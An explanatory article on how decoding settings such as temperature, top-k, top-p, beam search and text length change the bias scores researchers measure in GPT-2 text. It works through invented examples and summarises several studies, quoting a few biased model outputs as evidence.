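# How decoding settings distort bias evaluations of GPT-2: repetition penalties, n-gram blocking and sampling temperature

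## How bias is measured in text that GPT-2 generates

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that continues a piece of text, released by OpenAI in 2019. Researchers who study social bias often have it continue sentences about women and men, or about Black and white people, and then score the results. These bias scores depend on both the model and the decoding settings, which control how the model's next-token scores are turned into text without changing its weights. If researchers change the model and the settings together and the bias score falls, they do not yet know which change lowered it.

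### From tokens to text

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019. The version with 124 million parameters (learned weights) came out in February, the one with 355 million in May and the one with 774 million in August. The largest, with 1.5 billion, followed about nine months after the first, and OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the field needed standards for studying bias. Some papers give the two smallest sizes as 117 and 345 million because OpenAI at first miscounted. OpenAI corrected the figures in its notes to the code, and the hosting site DagsHub has a copy.

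The name "GPT-2" also causes some confusion. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019), which introduced the model, reserves the name for the largest version. On Hugging Face, where researchers usually download the model, "gpt2" means the smallest version, according to the site's *GPT-2* page. *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation* (Akyürek, Kocyigit et al., 2022) describes its GPT-2 as the 1.5-billion-parameter model but links to the page for the 124-million-parameter one.

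Radford and colleagues trained all four on about eight million web pages to which Reddit users had linked, leaving out Wikipedia. The training task was to predict the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word; GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them and can take in up to 1,024 at a time. The model treats the probability of a whole text as a product of next-token probabilities:

p(text) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

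At each position the network computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, a step that D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, sets out for GPT-2. For token i with logit zᵢ,

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

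A separate decoding step then uses the network's probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely one. Sampling draws one at random, in proportion to the probabilities, and settings such as temperature, top-p, repetition penalties and n-gram blocking change those probabilities, or rule tokens out, before the draw. The program appends the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, so a different choice early on changes the probabilities at every later step.

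### Prompts, continuations and scorers

Open-ended text has no right answer to count errors against. In their survey *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) observe that researchers therefore define bias loosely, as inequality between demographic groups, and measure it through stand-ins such as sentiment. Most researchers look at bias towards the people the text describes.

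The cleanest design uses prompts that differ only in the group they name. *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2019) uses ten templates, five about occupation (such as "XYZ worked as") and five about respect (such as "XYZ was known for"), and replaces XYZ with each of six groups: woman, man, Black person, White person, gay person and straight person. The medium-sized GPT-2 continued "The woman worked as" with "a prostitute under the name of Hariya", and "The man worked as" with a job selling cars at the local Wal-Mart.

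Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *BOLD*, took their prompts from Wikipedia because hand-written templates may provoke the bias they are meant to detect. BOLD, short for Bias in Open-Ended Language Generation Dataset, contains 23,679 sentence beginnings of six to nine words, covering 43 groups in five domains: profession, gender, race, religion and political ideology. A typical gender prompt is "Anthony Tyler Quinn is an American actor who". Two BOLD prompts about a man and a woman also differ in whatever else Wikipedia's writers chose to mention. Dhamala and colleagues reduced this problem by using only actors for the gender domain, so that profession would not vary with gender. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025), a survey, adds that BOLD covers only English and may inherit Wikipedia's own slant.

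Researchers then generate many continuations, because a single one is a random draw and provides little evidence. Akyürek and colleagues took 20 per prompt, while Sheng and colleagues took 500 for each group in each of their two contexts. Even with 500 texts per group, chance alone can produce a gap of nearly six percentage points between two groups if about 30 percent of each group's texts are negative.

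A scorer then reads each text. Four kinds are common:

- A toxicity classifier looks for abusive or threatening language. BOLD's is a neural network trained on labelled internet comments.
- A sentiment scorer rates the overall tone. The usual one, VADER, combines a list of positive and negative words with rules for context, and returns a number between −1 and 1.
- A regard classifier judges whether the text presents the group positively, neutrally or negatively.
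- A word counter compares male words such as "he" and "man" with female ones such as "she" and "woman".

Sheng and colleagues introduced regard in their 2019 paper because sentiment misses some of what people mean by bias. Two popular sentiment tools rated "XYZ worked as a pimp for 15 years" as neutral, though most readers would think less of XYZ for it. In "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", the tone is sad but the regard is positive. When people labelled GPT-2-style continuations for sentiment and regard, the two sets of labels agreed closely on the respect templates (a rank correlation of 0.95) and less on the occupation templates (0.70). Sheng and colleagues had only 302 usable labelled texts for their regard classifier. They trained it on 212 of them, and it reached an accuracy of just under 80 percent on a test set of 30.

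The other scorers also have weaknesses. Akyürek and colleagues found that the toxicity classifier gave 0.98 out of 1 to a continuation in which a bride is raped, although nothing in the text insults her. A score may also depend on the name of a group rather than on how the text describes that group, so Dhamala and colleagues replaced people's names with "Person" before scoring. Their word counter agreed well with human ratings (a rank correlation of 0.88), but their toxicity and sentiment scorers agreed only moderately (0.58 and 0.52).

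The last step reduces the scores to a group gap, which is either a difference or a ratio. With BOLD's gender prompts, 27.9 percent of GPT-2's texts about men and 33.0 percent of those about women showed negative regard. The difference is 5.1 percentage points and the ratio, women to men, is 1.18. Akyürek and colleagues use the ratio of average scores:

ratio = (mean score of texts for group 1) / (mean score of texts for group 2)

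The choice between reporting a ratio and reporting a difference matters most when the scorer flags few texts. Across all of BOLD's text sources, 0.297 percent of the texts for African Americans counted as toxic, compared with 0.077 percent of those for Asian Americans. The first rate is almost four times the second, but the difference is about a fifth of a percentage point.

### What the score depends on

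The measured score thus has at least four inputs, and it helps to write them out:

B(model, decoding settings, prompts, scorer)

B is the gap between groups, or one group's rate if a study reports that instead. The decoding settings include the maximum text length. Finite sampling also adds noise.

Changing either the prompts or the scorer can reverse a conclusion about bias. In Sheng and colleagues' 2019 experiment, GPT-2 produced more negative associations for men on the respect templates and more for women on the occupation templates. Akyürek and colleagues scored GPT-2's continuations of BOLD prompts with two sentiment tools. VADER gave a female-to-male ratio of 1.03, slightly favourable to women, and a neural classifier gave 0.94, slightly unfavourable. Researchers have learned to name their prompts and scorers because these are visibly part of the test, but decoding settings are easier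 to overlook. Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* that some papers on bias don't report them.

A confound is something other than the cause under study that differs between two conditions and could explain the difference in results. Suppose a researcher compares an old model under settings d₁ with a new one under settings d₂, on the same prompts and with the same scorer. The change in the score splits into two parts:

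B(new, d₂) − B(old, d₁) = [B(new, d₂) − B(old, d₂)] + [B(old, d₂) − B(old, d₁)]

The first bracket is the effect of the new model. The second is the confound, which is how much the new settings alone would have changed the old model's score. Separating the two requires running the old model under d₂.

BOLD's own comparison of models has this problem, because its appendix gives different settings for each model. Besides GPT-2, Dhamala and colleagues tested BERT, which was built to fill in missing words, and CTRL, which takes a code for the style of text to generate.

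| Model | Decoding settings | Negative regard, male prompts | Negative regard, female prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | top-k 40, top-p 0.95 | 27.9% | 33.0% |
| CTRL, Wikipedia style | repetition penalty 1.2, top-p 0.9 | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| CTRL, opinion style | repetition penalty 1.2, top-p 0.9 | 10.8% | 8.5% |
| CTRL, "thought" style | repetition penalty 1.2, top-p 0.9 | 8.8% | 6.7% |
| BERT | temperature 0.7 | 3.5% | 2.8% |

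GPT-2 has by far the highest rates and is the only model in the table with more negative texts about women than about men. Dhamala and colleagues suggest that training data may explain why some models produce more polarised text than others. Training data may well be the reason, but CTRL ran with a repetition penalty and GPT-2 ran without one, and the table cannot show how much of the gap between them comes from the penalty. The three CTRL rows are safe to compare with one another, as are the two columns within a row.

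### Two kinds of claim

The claim that GPT-2 is biased against women can be about the model's probabilities. For example, GPT-2 gives certain words a higher probability after "The woman worked as a" than after "The man worked as a". The claim can also be about the text GPT-2 generates under one particular decoding setting.

Greedy decoding can turn a small difference in the model's probabilities into a large difference in the generated text. Suppose the model gives "nurse" a probability of 12 percent and "teacher" 10 percent after a prompt about a woman, the reverse after a prompt about a man, and less to every other word. With plain sampling, 12 percent of the texts about women and 10 percent of those about men would mention a nurse, a gap of two percentage points. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely word, so it would make every woman a nurse and every man a teacher, a gap of 100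 points.

The two claims meet in one case. If the researcher samples straight from the softmax probabilities, with no truncation, penalty or change of temperature, then the average score over many texts estimates a property of the model's own distribution. Under any other setting it describes the model and the setting together. (Some measures skip generation and compare probabilities directly.)

A claim about bias under one decoding setting can be valid if it is limited to that setting. In *Bias Out-of-the-Box*, Kirk, Jun and colleagues (2021) collected 396,000 completions of prompts such as "The woman works as a" from the smallest GPT-2 model. They deliberately kept the default settings to see what a non-expert user would get. Eight occupations made up half of the output for women, while sixteen made up half of the output for men. These counts apply to GPT-2 at its default settings, and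 a different temperature would probably change how many different jobs appear.

### Why researchers still use GPT-2

GPT-2 is seven years old and far behind current models, but it is still heavily used. Kirk and colleagues chose it because it was the most downloaded text generator on Hugging Face, with 526,000 downloads in May 2021. Hugging Face has since shown 10,125,941 monthly downloads. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people use a model, since automated software tests download models too.

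GPT-2 is also convenient to study. Its weights are public, its smallest version runs on an ordinary laptop, and researchers can read every logit and switch off any part of the network. In 2026, D'Souza searched the smallest GPT-2 for neurons that respond to stereotypes and found that silencing the most influential ones barely changed how likely the model was to produce stereotyped text.

Researchers now also use this procedure on newer systems. *The Illusion of Debiasing* (2026) applies BOLD prompts and VADER to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026) scores continuations of BOLD's gender and race prompts for regard, sentiment and toxicity.

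GPT-2 also serves as a historical baseline. In *Harm Laundering in GPT Models*, Wyer, Black and Al Moubayed (2026) gathered 450,000 completions about women, men and people in general from 15 OpenAI models, ranging from all four sizes of GPT-2 to GPT-5. They used sentence beginnings such as "Women can" because this was the only format they considered that would run unchanged on every model. The gender gap in regard grew with release date, while the gap in toxicity showed no clear trend. Settings varied between model families. They call this variation "a feature, not a confound" because near-default settings reflect what users actually receive.

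That is a fair defence if the question is what users experience. But the paper also argues that safety training transformed the bias of successive models rather than reducing it, and the varying settings are a confound for that argument. They probably do not account for the paper's starkest result, the complete disappearance of sexual-violence themes by GPT-4, but they could much more easily account for a modest trend in a regard score.

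## How temperature, top-k and top-p reshape the probabilities

Temperature, top-k and top-p change the model's next-token probabilities without regard to what the tokens mean. They can still change how often GPT-2 produces negative text about one group and not another, because their effect on a category of words depends on whether the category's probability is concentrated in one word or spread over many.

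### Temperature

Temperature, written τ, divides every logit before the softmax:

pᵢ(τ) = exp(zᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change, so the three earlier tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, stay at 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At τ = 0.5 their probabilities become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and at τ = 2 they become 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19.

The same result follows from the probabilities alone. Dividing a logit by τ is the same as raising exp(zᵢ) to the power 1/τ, and the softmax denominator cancels because all tokens share it. As Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, show, this leaves

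pᵢ(τ) = pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

A temperature of τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to sum to one. Before rescaling, a temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities, and a temperature of 2 takes their square roots. Ratios between tokens change in the same way. If one token is 30 times as likely as another at τ = 1, it is 900 times as likely at τ = 0.5.

The larger of two probabilities is still the larger after this step, so temperature never changes the ranking of tokens. That makes it look harmless for a bias test, since the model's favourite word after each prompt stays the same. But a bias score seldom depends on one word. It depends on the total probability of a category C, such as all the words a scorer counts as negative:

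P(C; τ) = Σ_{i in C} pᵢ^(1/τ) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/τ)

Temperature does not preserve the order of these totals.

### Greedy decoding and beam search

As τ falls towards zero, the most likely token's probability approaches 1, so sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Greedy decoding stops at an end-of-text token or the maximum length.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, derive greedy decoding and temperature sampling from a single problem. Choose next-token probabilities q that maximise

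Σᵢ qᵢzᵢ + τH(q)

where H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability spreads over the tokens. The solution is the temperature formula above. With τ = 0 the entropy term disappears, and all the probability goes to the token with the highest logit. (If two tokens tie, the program needs a rule for choosing between them.)

Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that greedy decoding does not necessarily find the most probable text, because it only picks the most probable token at each step. Suppose the first token is X with probability 0.45 or Y with probability 0.55. Only one token can follow X, while two tokens are equally likely after Y. Greedy decoding picks Y and produces a text with probability 0.275, although the text that starts with X has probability 0.45.

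Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several candidate texts, a number called the beam width. At each step it does the following:

1. It extends every candidate with every possible next token.
2. It scores each extended text by the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities.
3. It keeps the highest-scoring texts, up to the beam width, and drops the rest.

When the candidates have ended or reached the maximum length, beam search returns the one with the highest score. With a width of two, it would keep both X and Y above and return the text that starts with X. With a width of one, it is the same as greedy decoding.

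High probability does not guarantee good text. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) ran beam search with a width of 32 on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2, and the model repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. This is one reason researchers usually sample when they generate open-ended text.

### A gap that reverses

Consider an invented model that has to choose one word after a prompt about group A or group B. Its probabilities are:

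- **Group A:** one negative word at 0.30, one neutral word at 0.35 and 35 other neutral words at 0.01 each.
- **Group B:** one neutral word at 0.60 and 40 negative words at 0.01 each.

At τ = 1 the chance of a negative word is 0.30 for group A and 40 × 0.01 = 0.40 for group B, so the model looks more negative about B.

At τ = 0.5 every probability is squared before rescaling. For group A, the negative word has a weight of 0.30² = 0.09, the main neutral word 0.35² = 0.1225, and the 35 small words 35 × 0.01² = 0.0035 together. The chance of a negative word is

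0.09 / (0.09 + 0.1225 + 0.0035) = 0.09 / 0.216 ≈ 0.417

For group B, the neutral word has a weight of 0.60² = 0.36 and the 40 negative words 40 × 0.01² = 0.004 together, which gives

0.004 / (0.36 + 0.004) ≈ 0.011

The model now looks almost 40 times as negative about A as about B. Under greedy decoding, it picks the main neutral word for both groups, so the gap disappears.

| Temperature | Negative words, group A | Negative words, group B |
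|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.8% | 83.8% |
| 1 | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| 0.7 | 39.7% | 10.3% |
| 0.5 | 41.7% | 1.1% |
| 0.25 | 35.1% | under 0.001% |
| Greedy (τ → 0) | 0% | 0% |

The model is the same in every row. The two groups score equally at a temperature of about 0.93, so lowering the temperature only slightly from 1 can reverse the gap. As the temperature drops, Group A's rate rises and then falls. Its negative word first gains probability from the 35 low-probability words, then loses it to the slightly more likely neutral word.

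### Concentrated and scattered associations

Group A's negative association is concentrated in one word, and group B's is scattered over 40. If n equally likely words share a total probability q, each has a probability of q/n, and their combined weight before rescaling is

n × (q/n)^(1/τ)

At τ = 0.5, n words that share a probability q equally have a total weight of q²/n. If one word held all of group B's 0.40, its weight would be 0.16, but the 40 words that share it have a total weight of only 0.004. Low temperature therefore gives an association spread over n words less weight than one held by a single word, here by a factor of n. High temperature gives it more, which is why group B's rate reaches 84 percent at τ = 2.

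Language often scatters probability in this way, because the same idea can be worded in many ways. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe how "USA", "United States" and "U.S. of A." compete for probability as answers to the same question. GPT-3 ranked "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but ranked "Canada" higher when the correct option was written "U.S. of A.". They add that the split matters less when a model generates freely, since any correct form will do. That holds for plain sampling, where the chance of expressing an idea is the sum of the probabilities of its wordings. A low temperature shifts probability toward the most likely wordings, so an idea split across many wordings loses probability to an idea with only one.

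In the example, raising τ from 0.5 to 1 lowers group A's rate but raises group B's. *Quantifying Bias from Decoding Techniques in Natural Language Generation* (Das and Balke, 2022) suggests that a higher temperature lowers toxicity and negative sentiment because it makes neutral words more likely to be sampled, which dilutes the harmful ones. That explanation fits group A but not group B, because it holds only if the harmful words start near the top of the ranking and the neutral words lie below them.

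Real prompts about different groups can differ in how concentrated their continuations are. Kirk and colleagues' occupation counts suggest that the jobs GPT-2 assigns to women are more concentrated than those it assigns to men, but the counts don't show whether the same is true of negative descriptions.

Machine translation is a simpler case, in which the model chooses between a common pronoun and a rarer one. In *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation*, Roberts, Liang and colleagues (2020) found that lowering the temperature or using beam search made their models rely more heavily on the pronouns that were already more common in the training data. In translations into English, these were the male ones. Sampling recovered 35 percent of the uses of "she" and beam search only 4 percent, but this comparison mixes the effect of decoding with the effect of training, because they had trained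 the beam-search model for just a third of an epoch (a pass through the training data) so that the two would match in translation quality.

### Top-k and top-p

Top-k and top-p remove unlikely tokens altogether. Both choose a set S of tokens to keep, set all other probabilities to zero and rescale:

p′ᵢ = pᵢ / Σ_{j in S} pⱼ if token i is in S, and 0 otherwise

For top-k, S contains the k most likely tokens. Top-p adds tokens to S, from most to least likely, until their probabilities sum to at least p. Unlike temperature, both methods preserve the ratios between the probabilities of the tokens in S.

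Researchers introduced these cuts to improve the quality of the text. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) sampled from the 10 most likely words because fully random sampling sometimes produces a very unlikely word, and the model has not learned to continue from such mistakes. A fixed k suits some positions better than others, because a small k makes the text bland when many words are plausible, and a large k lets in bad words when only a few are. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues proposed top-p, which they call nucleus sampling, so that the number of candidate words would adapt to the position.

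The number of words top-p keeps varies widely on GPT-2. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) report in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that top-p keeps more than ten thousand words after "The". After "Donald", the 774-million-parameter model gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p at 0.95 keeps only that word. They object that top-p can remove quite likely words in this way. The same threshold could also leave thousands of words available after a prompt about one group and only a handful after a prompt about another.

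Applied to the two invented groups at τ = 1, the settings give these results:

| Setting | Negative words, group A | Negative words, group B |
|---|---|---|
| No truncation | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 46.2% | 1.6% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 41.1% | 13.0% |
| Top-k, k = 30 | 32.3% | 32.6% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 30.0% | 39.4% |
| Top-p, p = 0.5 | 46.2% | 0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.8 | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 33.3% | 33.3% |
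| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 31.6% | 36.8% |

With k = 10, group A keeps its two main words and eight small ones, which total 0.73, so its negative share is 0.30/0.73, or 41.1 percent. Group B keeps its neutral word and nine negative ones, so its negative share is 0.09/0.69, or 13.0 percent. The words at 0.01 are tied, so the program has to choose arbitrarily which to keep. The choice doesn't affect the result here because each group's tied words are all of one kind, but it could if they were mixed.

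Truncation reverses the gap for the same reason low temperature does. It removes low-probability words, which are neutral for group A and negative for group B. At p = 0.9, the value used in BOLD's CTRL runs, a researcher would find no gap. Dhamala and colleagues found that the favoured group in GPT-2's output switched as they varied top-p.

Settings that produce equally good text can produce different gaps between groups. In *A Systematic Characterization of Sampling Algorithms for Open-ended Language Generation*, Nadeem, He and colleagues (2020) compared temperature, top-k and top-p on the smallest GPT-2, further trained on news and Wikipedia text. They found no significant difference between the methods in the trade-off between quality and diversity. For example, k = 30 performed much like k = 500 with a temperature of 0.8. In the invented example, k = 30 gives nearly equal rates of 32.3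 and 32.6 percent, while the other setting gives 36.9 percent for group A and 19.3 percent for group B.

Researchers often combine temperature with truncation. Top-k keeps the same tokens whether it is applied before or after temperature, because temperature does not change the ranking. Top-p may keep different tokens depending on which the software applies first.

### From one token to a long continuation

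Each token also affects the probabilities of all later ones. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) proposes that most of the tokens a model is likely to sample change only the wording, while a few change the content of what follows. If a prompt about a person continues with a crime rather than a job, many of the later words will probably be negative too.

Low temperature makes such early choices last longer. Suppose that, after the first word in the invented example, every later word is either negative or neutral and has an 80 percent chance of being the same kind as the word before. At τ = 1 the initial gap of 10 percentage points shrinks by 40 percent with each word, and after ten more words it is only 0.06 points. At τ = 0.5 the 80 percent chance becomes

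0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 94%

and the initial gap of about 41 points shrinks by only 12 percent with each word. After ten more words it is still almost 12 points. GPT-2 looks back much further than one word, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. Repetition can strengthen it: Holtzman, Buys and colleagues found that each time a phrase repeats, the model usually gives it a higher probability of appearing again.

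Small cuts also compound over the length of a text. If top-p at 0.95 removes the full 5 percent of probability at every step, only about 36 percent (0.95²⁰) of 20-token texts drawn by plain sampling will contain no token that top-p would have removed. Top-p could never produce the other 64 percent.

A temperature of 0.5 squares and rescales probabilities one token at a time, not over whole texts. Shih, Sadigh and Ermon (2023), in *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling*, call ordinary temperature "myopic" for this reason. In the earlier example with X and Y, squaring and rescaling the probabilities of the three complete texts would lower the chance of starting with Y from 55 to 43 percent, because Y's probability is split between two texts. Ordinary temperature squares only the first token's probabilities, which raises the chance of Y to 60 percent. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*,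 prove that the two procedures differ in general, and that ordinary low temperature favours tokens with many individually unlikely continuations. A scattered association therefore loses weight if its words are alternatives at the same step, but it can gain weight if they all follow a common opening word.

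## What temperature, truncation and text length do to measured bias

In the invented example above, lowering the temperature or removing unlikely words reversed the gap between two groups. Four studies from 2021 and 2022 looked for similar effects in real GPT-2 text. All four found that decoding settings change bias scores, and two found settings that change which group looks worse off. However, raising the temperature led GPT-2 to produce more negative text in one study and mostly less in another.

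| Study | GPT-2 model | Length of each text | Settings varied | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheng and colleagues (2021) | 124 million parameters | 15 to 18 words on average, with the prompt | Greedy, beam search, top-k and top-p, one setting each | Regard, sentiment, gendered words |
| Akyürek and colleagues (2022) | 124 million, judging by their link | 10 to 50 new tokens | Length, temperature, beam width | Ratios of toxicity, sentiment and regard |
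| Dhamala and colleagues (2022) | 124 million | One sentence | Temperature, top-k, top-p | Negative regard and sentiment |
| Das and Balke (2022) | 774 million | 50 tokens | Temperature, top-k, top-p, beam width | Toxicity and negative sentiment |

### Four decoding methods at one setting each

In their 2021 survey, Sheng and colleagues set the beam width to 16 and p to 0.95, and ran top-k with k = 40 at a temperature of 0.7. For the two sampling methods they generated 1,000 texts per group from the ten occupation and respect templates of 2019. GPT-2's texts showed negative regard at these rates:

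| Group in the prompt | Top-k | Top-p |
|---|---|---|
| Black person | 35% | 46% |
| White person | 24% | 36% |
| Man | 31% | 36% |
| Woman | 21% | 30% |
| Gay person | 53% | 53% |
| Straight person | 18% | 31% |

Top-p gave more negative text than top-k for five of the six groups. The gap between gay and straight people still shrank from 35 points to 22, because the texts about straight people became more negative while those about gay people did not. The gap between men and women also shrank, from 10 points to 6, though with 1,000 texts per group that change could be chance. The gap between Black and White people hardly changed. Sheng and colleagues fairly describe top-p as "less biased yet more negative" than top-k, but a reader who cares how often GPT-2 demeans people would prefer top-k.

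Top-k sampling ran at a temperature of 0.7, but the paper doesn't give a temperature for top-p. If top-p ran at the usual value of 1, the lower temperature for top-k may explain much of the difference between the two methods.

Greedy decoding and beam search return only one text per prompt. This left ten texts per group, too few to evaluate regard, so Sheng and colleagues compared all four methods on other scores. One of these, individual fairness, is the average distance between the sentiment of continuations for prompts that differ only in the country, occupation or name they mention. A score of zero means no difference. GPT-2 scored 0.19 with greedy decoding and with beam search, 0.32 with top-k and 0.36 with top-p.

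Most of this apparent increase in GPT-2's bias under sampling may be noise. With one text per prompt, the score is the average difference between pairs of single texts, and even two random continuations of the same prompt would differ. Sampling would therefore raise the score even for a model that treated every group alike. A program that returned the same sentence for every prompt would score zero, the best possible result. Sheng and colleagues point out that the ranking of decoding methods follows the diversity of the text. Across the same samples, GPT-2 used 845 different words with beam search, 880 with greedy decoding, 2,117 with top-k and 3,443 with top-p.

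Low diversity doesn't make the text less objectionable. For example, beam search continued the prompt "The Black person was known for" with "his blackness, but he was also known for his blackness".

On one test the decoding method made little difference. Sheng and colleagues gave GPT-2 2,019 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in African American English and the other in a dialect closer to that of white Americans. Between 12 and 20 percent of the continuations had negative sentiment, depending on the method and the dialect, but the gap between the dialects never exceeded three percentage points.

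### Text length

Akyürek and colleagues varied how many tokens GPT-2 added to each prompt. They used BOLD's gender prompts and a second set, by Debora Nozza and colleagues, made of short templates such as "The woman is the most". The ratio of average toxicity, female to male, came out as follows:

| Prompts | 10 tokens | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOLD | 1.07 | 1.35 | 1.30 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
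| Nozza and colleagues | 1.27 | 1.39 | 1.22 | 1.31 | 1.23 |

On BOLD, the measured toxicity of texts about women and men was nearly equal when generation stopped after 10 tokens, but texts about women were 43 percent more toxic when it stopped after 50. The second prompt set showed no steady trend. The effect of length also depended on the score used. On BOLD, the sentiment ratio barely changed with length, and regard for women relative to men fell only slowly.

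The effect was much larger for religion. At 10 tokens the texts about Sikhism were 18 times as toxic as those about Hinduism, and at 40 tokens they were 3.8 times as toxic. The ratio was lowest at 40 tokens and did not fall steadily with length. These swings probably have more to do with the use of ratios than with the religions, because a ratio can be large even when both averages are tiny, as in BOLD's own toxicity results. Akyürek and colleagues report only the ratios, so the size of the underlying averages is unclear.

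Length would matter for at least two reasons, the first of which is specific to this study. Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt and the continuation together, and a BOLD prompt is six to nine words long. At 10 tokens, around half of the text the classifier scores is therefore Wikipedia's wording, which stays the same whatever GPT-2 adds.

The second reason applies to any score that flags a text for containing something negative, since a longer text has more chances to do so. Suppose each word has a 2 percent chance of being negative in texts about one group and a 3 percent chance in texts about another, independently of the other words. The share of texts with at least one negative word is

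1 − (1 − 0.02)ⁿ and 1 − (1 − 0.03)ⁿ

for texts of n words. With 10 words the shares are 18 and 26 percent, a difference of 8 points and a ratio of 1.44. With 40 words they are 55 and 70 percent, a difference of 15 points and a ratio of 1.27. Longer texts make the gap look bigger as a difference and smaller as a ratio, though the model's choice of words is the same.

Two runs with the same maximum length can produce texts of different lengths, because the decoding method affects when a text ends. In Sheng and colleagues' samples, GPT-2's texts averaged 15.1 words with beam search and 18.2 with top-p.

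### Temperature can reverse the toxicity ratio

Akyürek and colleagues also varied temperature and length together on BOLD's gender prompts. At 10 tokens, GPT-2's texts about men were more toxic than its texts about women at a temperature of 0.6, but not at 1.

Because of that reversal, two papers could report opposite findings about the same model. The change behind it need not be large, since the ratio for 10 tokens was only 1.07 at default settings, already close to 1. The averages come from 20 texts per prompt, and the paper gives no margin of error.

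Greedy decoding gave far higher female-to-male toxicity ratios than sampling did. With beam search on the second prompt set, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 1.65 depending on text length and the number of beams, so texts about women were anywhere from 18 percent less toxic to 65 percent more toxic than texts about men. Some of this spread must come from the small number of texts, at least for greedy decoding, which produced one text per prompt. Running it again would return the same text, so the only way to get more texts is to use more prompts.

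### More randomness, more negative text

Both studies so far tried only a few values of each setting. Dhamala and colleagues (2022) swept p from 0.1 to 0.9, temperature from 0.4 to 0.9 and k from 10 to 2,000. At each value they generated 100 texts per prompt and cut each text to one sentence. They tested the smallest GPT-2 model and GPT-Neo 1.3B, an open model that EleutherAI patterned on GPT-3. The prompts were BOLD's gender prompts and the 2019 templates, extended to 11 groups.

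When only k changed, the share of GPT-2's texts with negative regard ranged from 16.5 to 36.8 percent for Asian people, 17.4 to 36.3 percent for Christians, and 17.6 to 31.8 percent for straight people. The highest share for each group was about twice the lowest, so a paper that reports one number per group doesn't show how much the result depends on k.

Settings that made GPT-2's text more diverse also made it more negative, in both regard and sentiment. Dhamala and colleagues measured diversity by how evenly GPT-2 spread its output over different three-word sequences. The correlation between diversity and negativity was above 0.83 on the templates and above 0.90 on BOLD for all three decoding methods.

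One worry is that random text is often garbled and the classifiers mistake it for negative text. To check this, Dhamala and colleagues randomly swapped words in 1,489 of the best sentences. With half the words swapped, the share that the classifier marked as negative in regard fell from 23.9 to 21.7 percent. They also had people label 164 low-quality texts, and those labels agreed fairly well with the classifier on regard (a rank correlation of 0.72) and less well on sentiment (0.51). Swapping words is only one way to garble a sentence, but the test makes it unlikely that classifier error explains the whole trend.

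They conclude that negativity is unrelated to text quality as rated by crowdworkers, but their own figures for temperature suggest otherwise. Three of the four correlations between quality and the negative scores lie between −0.84 and −0.88, so the better-rated temperatures also gave less negative text. Choosing a temperature because the output reads well may therefore also lower the bias score.

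### Gaps shrink while rates rise

As the text grew more negative overall, the differences between groups became smaller. When Dhamala and colleagues raised p, the share of GPT-Neo's texts showing negative regard rose from 14.2 to 34.9 percent for Christians and from 37.6 to 45.5 percent for atheists. The difference between the two groups fell from 23.4 points to 10.6, and the ratio from 2.6 to 1.3. GPT-2's texts about women and men followed the same pattern when temperature rose, as did the texts about straight and gay people when Sheng and colleagues switched from top-k to top-p.

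A plausible explanation is that less random settings keep the model to stock phrases, which may be flattering for one group and hostile for another, while more random settings bring in a broader mix of words that differs less between groups. Consistent with this, as p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of words found on a list of 4,783 negative words rose from 0.34 to 1.67 percent in text about Christians, but only from 2.26 to 2.63 percent in text about atheists.

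The paper's examples also show what a stock phrase can look like. At p = 0.2, the continuation for "the woman worked as a" was "prostitute for a year before she was arrested", while the man was a mechanic. At p = 0.8, she was a social worker and he was a lab technician. These are single texts chosen as illustrations, so they prove little. But a setting that produces fewer negative texts on average can still produce a demeaning one nearly every time for a particular prompt.

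In some cases the gap reversed. With GPT-2 and top-p, texts about Christians had better sentiment than texts about Muslims below about p = 0.65 and worse sentiment above it. With GPT-Neo and top-k, the gap between Black and White people reversed near k = 250. At some settings two groups scored about the same, as men and women did on regard with GPT-Neo at p = 0.5. A developer could choose such a setting and report no gender gap without changing the model.

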